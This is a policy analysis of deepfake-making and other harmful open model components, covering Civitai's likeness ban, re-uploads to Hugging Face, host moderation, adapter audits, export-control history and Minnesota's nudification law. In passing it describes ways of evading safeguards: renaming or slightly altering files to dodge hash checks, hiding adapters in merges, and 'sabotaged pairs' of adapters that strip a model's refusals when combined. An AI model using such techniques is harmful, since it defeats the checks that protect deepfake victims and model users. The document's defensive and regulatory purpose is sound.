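Developers can also retrain a finished model to remove its ability to draw nudity, which is known as unlearning. A small amount of further training can partly reverse most unlearning methods. In one of the more durable attempts, by Abdalla and colleagues, models resisted relearning for up to 2,500 training steps on sexual images and could still learn from harmless ones. A separate program that checks finished pictures is a much weaker control, because anyone who downloads the model can switch it off.

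Few developers report on any of this. None of the ten video developers described testing a model after retraining it on sexual material, although retrained versions are a major source of misuse. The researchers read only English-language reports, and only one developer replied to their questions. Testing takes time and money, and small laboratories are less able to afford a gradual release, in which the developer gives users online access before publishing the weights.

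The law can give developers a reason to pay for safeguards. An Arkansas law passed in April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue developers if their image technology lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make deepfakes. A developer can also change its terms after release. When Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit output from July 2025, Civitai removed Stability AI's core models from the Civitai image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). The removal did not affect what people could do with the models on their own machines.

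### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai's ban on models of real people came from commercial pressure more than from any law. 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* that payment processors had already pushed the site to stop people earning money from likeness content and to make that content harder to find. Civitai's card processor then stopped serving the site, and Civitai suspended card payments from 23 May 2025.

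Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated the day before, announced that the site would remove every model and image of a real person. The company said this was a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment partners and that it had to finish within the week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, a new US law against sharing non-consensual intimate images, and the EU's AI Act.

The ban covers all depictions of real people, however innocent. Civitai gives the example of fan art of Indiana Jones that looks like Harrison Ford, so a fan who makes film posters of an actor has to do it elsewhere. A total ban takes little work to enforce because moderators don't have to judge anyone's purpose. The company said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might let some likeness models return.

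Payment companies achieved within weeks what legislators had not, but they set their rules without public debate, and uploaders had no obvious way to challenge them. Pressure from payment companies works only on sites that need card payments and whose processors object to the content.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Users saved many of the files before Civitai deleted them. In July 2025, 404 Media found hundreds of people in a chat group who were still tracking down deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face, some with software that copied files in batches. They gave the uploads names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actor's name would not find the file. A separate website matched each old Civitai page to the file's new address on Hugging Face.

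The available figures suggest that a minority of the banned models moved to Hugging Face, although Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that the models "simply migrated" there. The reporter traced just over 5,000 copies on the site, and Wagner and Cetinić had recorded at least 50,000 deletions, so about one in ten had reappeared. The true share may be higher, because the reporter could find only copies that the archive listed. People also probably saved the most popular files first, in which case the copies would account for more than a tenth of past downloads.

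Wagner and Cetinić's list included each file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Exact copies have the same fingerprint even if their names differ, so Hugging Face could have used a list of Civitai's deletions to find these copies automatically. The check takes very little work but is easy to evade, because changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint.

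Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. In July 2025 they did not explicitly forbid models of real people, so an adapter of an actor did not clearly break them if it wasn't labelled for sexual use. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published in Transformer that month, described celebrity adapters that did clearly break the rules, because their names or descriptions said they were for use with BigLust, a pornographic image model. Hugging Face removed some of these adapters, but not all, after the reporter sent it links to them.

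Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one account with more than a dozen such adapters of people in and around politics. The file names again included BigLust. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their files were gone. Under the UK's tool offences, a host is protected if it promptly removes a prohibited file once it learns of it, so leaving reported files online is a legal risk there.

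Enforcement is also uneven for language models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored, or with similar words, in July 2026. The site's policy prohibits models designed for hacking. In October the site removed a model whose maker had advertised it for offensive cyberattacks, but the same maker's other "unrestricted" models stayed up. A model that refuses nothing was not necessarily designed for hacking, so moderators can't clearly tell whether it breaks the policy unless the uploader advertises that purpose.

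### The letter of July 2026

Political pressure on Hugging Face grew after AI Forensics reported how readily the site's browser demos undressed people in photographs. On 30 July 2026 Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to the company's chief executive. She asked how many such tools it had found and removed, how a victim could report one, and what role the host, the demo's operator and the model's developer each played in preventing misuse. She asked for answers by 20 August but did not order any changes. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content.

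Hassan also asked about Hugging Face's reported position that it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole site. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics told WIRED that the company could do so easily. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests demos and flags those able to produce non-consensual intimate imagery. The prototype is good evidence that a host can find risky demos, but it doesn't settle whether filtering every request would be practical, because testing a demo occasionally takes far less computing than checking everything people do with it.

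### What a host can see

Demos run on the host's machines, so its operators can test them directly. An adapter file is harder to judge because it produces nothing until someone loads it into a base model, so a moderator can't check it for sexual content just by looking, as they could with a photograph. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes a similar point, that models need more analysis than static content. The host still has several clues about what an adapter does.

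| Clue | What it can reveal | How it can mislead or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Declared base model | That an adapter is for a pornographic model such as BigLust | Many adapters name a general base, and some name the wrong one |
| Names, tags and sample images | A real person's name or a sexual purpose | The uploader can choose neutral ones |
| Recommended pairings | That the maker expects people to add an explicit model | The maker can post the advice elsewhere |
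| Download patterns | Which files the same accounts tend to download | Downloading two files does not mean combining them |
| File fingerprint | An exact copy of a file that a site has removed | Any small change to the file defeats it |

The clues in the first three rows are public, and Hawkins and colleagues used published metadata alone to find tens of thousands of likeness models. A host could check these clues at upload for very little money, but uploaders adapt. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED that sample pictures on Hugging Face had become suggestive instead of openly sexual, probably because uploaders had realised that explicit pictures might attract moderators.

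Download patterns are a poor basis for accusing anyone. Suppose 5% of a site's million users have downloaded a popular adult base model and 2% have downloaded an adapter for a particular actor's likeness. Even if the two choices are unrelated, about 1,000 people will have both files. Tracking downloads by account also reveals much about people's private interests. Counting total downloads of each file is less intrusive and can still help a host decide which combinations to test first.

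### Records and checks before a merge

A merged model's weights do not show which components went into it, so the person merging them has to record this at the time. A provenance record lists the base model, every other component with its fingerprint and strength, and the merging method. If a host later discovers that an adapter is harmful, the host can use these records to find the merged models that contain it.

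Because merging is arithmetic, a host can also check a record's accuracy by repeating the calculation with the listed files and comparing the result with the uploaded weights. A record that left out an adapter would fail this check. But someone could evade it by first folding the adapter into another component and listing that component as original.

Records are of little use if the components themselves are mislabelled. Aharon and colleagues, whose audit most public adapters failed, also measured how much damage mislabelled files do. Besides checking each adapter's declared base, they calculated the size of its changes to the weights:

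size = √(sum of the squares of all the changes)

To pass, an adapter had to score above 1.0. The four that passed for Llama 3.1 scored between 1.07 and 16.62. One advertised as adding programming skill scored 0.02 and had almost no effect. Another scored about 46, but its maker had trained it for Llama 3. Its web page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, while its configuration file listed Llama 3.

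The researchers then merged different sets of adapters into Llama 3.1 at full strength and gave each merged model 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Adapters in the merge | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Four that passed the audit | 61.5% |
| The same four and the near-empty one | 61.2% |
| The same four and the one for Llama 3 | 38.1% |
| Two that passed and both faulty ones | 49.1% |

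The last row shows the researchers' original set of adapters, before any audit. It lost 21.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for four sound adapters. Faulty files had inflated the apparent damage from merging by about 12 points, which the paper's summary rounds to roughly 10. Nearly all of the inflation came from the adapter with the wrong base model.

A quick trial would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers compared the model's answers to ten short prompts with and without the Llama 3 adapter, the difference looked normal. The only sign of the problem was the base model named in the configuration file.

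The audit checks whether files are what their labels claim, not whether they are safe. Failing it is not a sign of danger, because many rejected adapters work properly on the base model they were made for. But accurate labels make it easier to work out why a merged model became less safe. A workable procedure for someone who merges components is as follows.

1. **Confirm the base.** Compare the base model's fingerprint with the developer's published one, and check the base named in each adapter's configuration file. This takes minutes, and a hosting site could automate it.
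2. **Record the components.** Save their fingerprints, strengths and the merging method, and publish the record with the merged model.
3. **Test the merged model and the original in the same way.** For a language model, this means harmful requests in both plain and reworded forms. At five seconds per answer, 400 requests to each model take a little over an hour. For an image model, testers can use a likeness adapter of an invented person, so that the test doesn't create abusive images of anyone.
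4. **Test the most-used combinations first.** This step suits hosts and services more than individuals. In Alibaba's records, only 68 pairs of adapters recurred among the frequently used ones. At 40 seconds per image, making 100 test images for each pair would take one machine about 76 hours.

The procedure would help a school or company that wants a safe model, and it could catch an accidental loss of refusals before anyone relied on the model. It would not stop someone who wants a harmful model and has no reason to keep a record.

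### Determined users and casual ones

The strongest objection to all these controls is that determined users will work around them in private, and there is good evidence that some do. Volunteers began organising to save Civitai's files before the site announced the ban. On the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied, adapters were still the most discussed resource in the six months after the ban. Wan and the first Stable Diffusion are already on many computers, and anyone who has a base model and an adapter can combine them without a website.

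Kamachee and colleagues reply that a control can reduce harm without stopping everyone. They point to online piracy, where people who search hard enough can still find illegal copies. One study they cite concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They also note that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may be less likely to persist when a tool is hard to find.

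The piracy comparison supports the idea that obstacles matter but doesn't show how large the effect would be here. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy a legal copy, whereas a person who wants sexual images of a classmate has no lawful substitute and may keep searching or give up. Nobody appears to have counted abusive images before and after Civitai's ban, which would be a much better test. The file counts for Stable Diffusion 2 and for reappearances on Hugging Face also fit this idea, but they don't measure the number of victims.

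Friction probably most affects people who use ready-made tools. The people who sent requests to AI Forensics' demos only had to upload a photograph and type a sentence. Some could have assembled a model at home, but others would have lacked the skill, hardware or patience. For them, a host that blocks the demo removes the easiest option, even if every component remains available elsewhere.

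## How far each rule overreaches: six test cases

Obstacles that discourage casual misusers can also hinder people who are doing nothing wrong. How far a rule overreaches is hard to judge from its wording if nobody has enforced it. Export control is a well-documented example. Governments wrote a rule against spying software, found that it covered much of the work that protects people from spying, and spent years repairing it.

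### The intrusion-software controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments, 41 at the time, that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, each under its own laws. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. Britain and France responded by negotiating a new entry on "intrusion software" in 2013 (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

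Under the definition, intrusion software evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protective measures. It must also extract data, alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside. Governments controlled the tools for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, officials who helped draft the entry indicated they had never meant to catch legitimate research tools.

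The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software still covered legitimate tools. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, pointed out that programmers routinely change execution paths. Microsoft's Detours library does it so that engineers can repair and monitor software, and BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, did it to install itself.

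In May 2015 the US government proposed to apply the entry strictly. The draft rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS said the entry covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks, and proprietary research on software flaws. Martin and Willis (2015) objected on Google's behalf that the company might need tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover its engineers' emails, bug reports and some conversations.

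The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments and abandoned the draft. US negotiators failed to change the international entry in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. BIS adopted the changes in *Information Security Controls* (2021) and added an exception of its own.

| Caught by mistake | Repair |
|---|---|
| Defensive products that interact with intrusion software | The 2017 entry covers software for "command and control" of it, a narrower group |
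| Reports of software flaws, and information shared during an attack | The 2017 entry excludes technology exchanged for these purposes |
| Programs that install updates | The 2017 entry excludes products limited to basic updates and upgrades |
| Ordinary sales of security tools abroad | The 2021 exception allows most of them, unless the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission |

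The US rule took effect on 7 March 2022 (Arnold & Porter, 2022), more than eight years after governments agreed on the entry. Some lawful trade still needs a licence. Exporters made 980 shipments in 2020 under the categories that the rule changed, and BIS calculated that 120 of them, about one in eight, would not have qualified for the exception.

Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, explains why the original definition failed. Its drafters wanted to avoid judging anyone's intent, so they described a technique. But a program's "standard" path is whatever its programmers meant it to do, which generally can't be worked out from the code. Drafters of a rule for AI components face the same problem, because they can't tell from an adapter's weights what its maker wanted. Bratus and colleagues had proposed controlling software that sends data out of a computer without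 informed permission. That definition depends on consent, which also separates a lawful nude image from an abusive one.

The 2015 draft also contained an entry on network surveillance systems, which drew far fewer comments. The entry covered only products that performed every function on a list. The regulations also forbade exporting equipment if the exporter intended it to be combined with other equipment to make such a system. The smaller number of comments is weak evidence, since perhaps few companies sold these products, but it suggests that industry can tolerate a rule about combinations if the rule specifies the result and depends on the exporter's intention.

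### Six cases under five rules

The following cases test how far each kind of rule would reach.

- A clinic publishes an adapter that answers medical questions, and a stranger merges it into a harmful model.
- A satirist publishes a likeness adapter of a prime minister for parody sketches.
- A company publishes a base model that draws nude adults who do not exist.
- A programmer publishes general software for merging models.
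- An attacker publishes two adapters that pass inspection separately but remove a model's refusals when merged.
- Someone publishes a workflow file that lists an actor's likeness adapter and a pornographic base model, and advertises it for making nude pictures of the actor.

A good rule would cover the attacker and the publisher of the workflow file, but not the clinic, the satirist, the company or the programmer.

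The component threshold in the table is the EU's one-third computing test. The catch-all is the draft licence rule for suppliers who know what a recipient plans, as it applies before officials send any notices. The knowledge duty requires suppliers to resolve red flags before they supply a file. The tool offence is section 99 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act. The host duty requires a site to review what its pages display and to act on complaints about sexual abuse or sabotage.

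| Case | Right result | Component threshold | Catch-all | Knowledge duty | Tool offence | Host duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical adapter | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Parody adapter | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Unclear |
| Adult base model | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Missed |
| Merging software | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
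| Sabotaged pair | Caught | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Unclear |
| Workflow file | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The adult base model is the most doubtful case because it is the only one of these files whose maker might use enough computing to reach the threshold. Retraining the first Stable Diffusion on eight data-centre processors would take more than eight months, so most such models fall short. A company that did reach the threshold would have to provide documentation, whatever kind of images its model produced.

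Under the knowledge duty, the model's users put the publisher's compliance in doubt. If someone asks in the comments which celebrity adapters work best, the publisher has seen a red flag but cannot withhold a public file from one person. Under the tool offence, a jury might consider the model's reputation, such as BigLust's among uploaders of celebrity adapters. That reputation shouldn't be enough to convict the publisher, because strangers created it and the offence concerns the publisher's own purpose in supplying the model.

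The satirist's main risk is that the prime minister's office reports the adapter as a deepfake tool, and a busy host might then delete it without checking. Civitai would remove it anyway, because it bans models of real people. The tool offence would become relevant if the parody were a realistic nude, such as one showing the prime minister as the emperor with no clothes.

The attacker with the sabotaged pair may not know of any recipient's plans, and a duty that depends on knowing those plans would then miss the attacker. A duty that depends on knowing what the combination does would still apply. A host could act once someone reported the pair, but the two pages might show nothing suspicious before then. Section 99 does not apply because it covers only sexual images.

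The catch-all does not cover the workflow file because the draft applies to components, and the file is a list of names and settings that contains no weights. A kit rule would cover the file if its publisher also supplied the components.

Official notices could completely change the catch-all column. An agency could name the medical adapter, the parody adapter or the adult base model without finding its maker at fault, just as one notice in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every user.

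Without such notices, none of the five rules clearly catches a lawful supplier, mainly because four of them depend on someone's purpose or knowledge, or on specific warning signs. Lawmakers do not always include these conditions, and a host may not have time to apply them to thousands of files.

### Minnesota's ban on undressing tools

Minnesota's 2026 law is a tool ban without a purpose test. According to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*, anyone who owns or controls a website, application or program must not let a user access, download or use it "to nudify an image or video". The law applies to realistic images of identifiable people. Each violation can cost $500,000, and the person in the image can sue. The ban's wording mentions neither that person's consent nor the supplier's purpose, so a company that makes nude images of an adult performer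 at her request appears to break it.

According to the Minnesota House Research Department (2026), the main exemption is for tools that require the user's technical skill, which the Minnesota Legislature defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". Traditional photo-editing software should qualify, and so should merging software, which produces weights instead of pictures and takes some knowledge to use well.

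The exemption works less well for model files. If a court treated weights as software, the company with the adult base model could be liable, because a user can load a likeness adapter into it in seconds with little skill. Even the satirist might be liable, since the parody adapter would supply the face. Yet the exemption could protect a supplier whose tool is hard to use, even though a skilled user's deepfake does the same harm to the person in it.

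xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 27 July 2026, arguing that the law was overbroad and restricted speech because of its content. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the district court declined to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, quotes Judge Donovan Frank's view that banning the supply of such tools was "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology. On 2 October an appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Neither decision settles whether the law is constitutional.

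Mike Masnick of Techdirt has no sympathy for undressing apps but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad". He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. The older law defined the images precisely, applied only to people who shared them intentionally and without consent, and had seven exemptions, including for medicine, journalism and research.

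Other civil liberties advocates disagree with Masnick. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) supported the bill in February, describing its target as "non-consensual explicit deepfake content". If that is the target, supporters would lose little by limiting the ban to non-consensual content, and the change would remove one of the strongest objections to it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A host that has to find abusive files among thousands will probably use an automatic screen. As a hypothetical example, suppose a site has 100,000 adapters and people use 1% of them for abuse. The screen catches 90% of the abusive adapters and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

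| | Adapters | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for abuse | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Not used for abuse | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 | 94,150 |

The share of flags that are correct is

900 ÷ (900 + 4,950) ≈ 15%

A screen that sounds 90% accurate is wrong about 85% of the files it flags, because harmless adapters outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1. If the host deletes every flagged file, it removes more than five harmless adapters for each abusive one. Reviewing each flagged file for ten minutes instead would take one person about 24 weeks.

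Screening only the adapters that depict real people makes the flags much more accurate. In Wagner and Cetinić's count, about 15% of the adapters on Civitai did so. If the same share applies here and includes all 1,000 abusive adapters, the host can screen 15,000 adapters instead of 100,000. The screen still catches 900 abusive adapters but wrongly flags only 700 others, so 56% of the flags are correct. The satirist's adapter also depicts a real person, though, so it is as likely to be wrongly flagged as before.

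The problem is far worse for sabotaged language-model adapters, which are probably much rarer. If 10 of the 100,000 adapters were sabotaged, the same screen would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so fewer than 1 flag in 500 would be correct. A host could use such a screen to choose which adapters to test further, but not to accuse anyone.

### Whether model weights are speech

US law makes it hard for the government to license speech before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is prudent advice because if lawmakers leave the protections out, a court that later decides weights are speech could strike down the whole system.

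The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected, and allow a prompt decision by a court. An agency that wanted to stop the parody adapter under similar rules would have to give its reasons and quickly defend them before a judge.

The best argument against imposing these limits on the government is that weights are not speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Extra procedure also adds risk,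 because if a developer publishes a dangerous model while a court is still deciding, nobody can recall it.

Others would give weights more protection. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. On that view, a restriction must satisfy strict scrutiny, so the government must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It does not treat a model's answers as messages from one human to another, but it accepts that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

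Rozenshtein has the better argument about what weights are, but that argument does not defeat Vagle's proposal. A short hold before publication, with a firm deadline for the court, would address most of the danger from delay. A file can also matter to free speech even if nobody can read it. Banning the parody adapter would take away a satirist's means of making a political joke, much as banning printing presses would restrict newspapers.

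The workflow file has a stronger claim to be speech than any of the adapters because people can read it, but the law can still restrict it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting or linking to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court treated the order as aimed at what the program did, not at the ideas in it. A US law against supplying workflow files for abusive images would be easier to defend on the same basis if it left articles about the technique alone.

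### Whether a ban on open weights could work

Some proposals would go further and ban developers from publishing weights at all. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what such a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

A ban on open models faces strong practical objections. It cannot recall models that people already have, and one country's ban does not bind developers elsewhere. Just Security notes that people on every continent now publish and adapt open models, and predicts that export controls will fail as a result. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares the existing approach to guarding a factory whose blueprints are already online. A worldwide ban also raises a sovereignty problem, because a hospital in a country without a large AI company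 could no longer run an open model on its own machines and would have to rent a model from a foreign supplier.

A ban would also overreach badly in the six cases. It would prohibit the adult base model however people used it, and leave the clinic and the satirist without new base models to build on. It would do little about the workflow file, which can list models already in circulation.

The strongest reply is that governments can restrict a few dangerous releases without banning the rest. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes export controls on open models but suggests that developers assess each model before release, under independent oversight, and give the riskiest ones, such as those that could help design biological weapons, only to vetted researchers. Old copies matter less over time if people move to newer models, so decisions about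 the next release can still reduce harm.

This reply is convincing for large language models, because few developers can train one and dangerous knowledge may be in the base model from the start. It is much less convincing for sexual deepfakes, because the necessary base models are already public.

### Ways to narrow a rule

A purpose test makes a rule depend on why a supplier provides a file, as well as what the file can do. This protects the clinic, the satirist, the company and the programmer. It would do more than any other change to repair Minnesota's ban, and it was central to the Wassenaar repair. DLA Piper (2021) quotes the exemption for people who share information about a software flaw "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". But people can disguise their purpose, as the attacker could by giving each half of the sabotaged pair a useful skill. Judging purpose from all the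 circumstances, as under section 99, makes it harder to disguise.

A safe harbour protects suppliers who took reasonable steps to prevent misuse, even if someone still misuses the file. The UK offence has a defence of this kind. A safe harbour would mainly help the company with the adult base model. Others may dispute that the company's purpose is innocent, but it can take real precautions, such as keeping real people's names out of its training captions, removing comments that recommend celebrity adapters, and acting on reports of abuse. Lawmakers would need to give examples of sufficient steps, or cautious companies would assume that nothing is enough. A safe harbour is of little use to the clinic, which cannot know which merge to guard against.

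A rule against the sabotaged pair needs a research exemption. Li and colleagues built pairs like this to demonstrate the danger, so a rule broad enough to cover the attacker would also cover them. Martin and Willis argued in 2015 that nobody should need a licence to report a flaw to the company that can fix it. The equivalent for AI components would be a right to make a harmful combination for testing and send it to the developers or hosts concerned, whether or not the researcher works for a university. The exemption need not cover publishing a working pair. It can be narrower for sexual images, because researchers can test most of the tools that make them with invented faces.

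With notice before liability, a supplier faces no penalty until someone reports a specific problem and the supplier fails to respond. This suits the clinic, which can add a warning or retrain its medical adapter if a researcher reports that the adapter weakens one base model's refusals. It also protects a host that unknowingly stores half of a sabotaged pair. The programmer gains less, because there is nothing useful to do about a report that someone misused general merging software. Notice can make things worse for the satirist, because the politician is the person most likely to complain. A host should therefore let uploaders answer a disputed complaint before removing anything, unless the complaint concerns sexual images. Notice also does nothing for people harmed before the first report. The publisher of the workflow file should not get a warning before facing liability, because the publisher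 advertised the file's purpose.

Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. The overbroad Wassenaar entry stayed on the international list for four years, partly because all the member governments had to agree to change it. If the entry had been set to lapse unless renewed, its supporters would have had to defend the wording much sooner. Expiry would be most useful for official notices that catch the medical adapter, the parody adapter or the adult base model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict AI models temporarily, with mandatory disclosures, court review and possibly a congressional override. But even short orders can make developers cautious. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that a promise not to require approval before release means little if officials can restrict a model at any time afterward.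 Temporary orders therefore also need a clear standard for when they can be issued, so that the clinic can tell before publishing whether its adapter is at risk.
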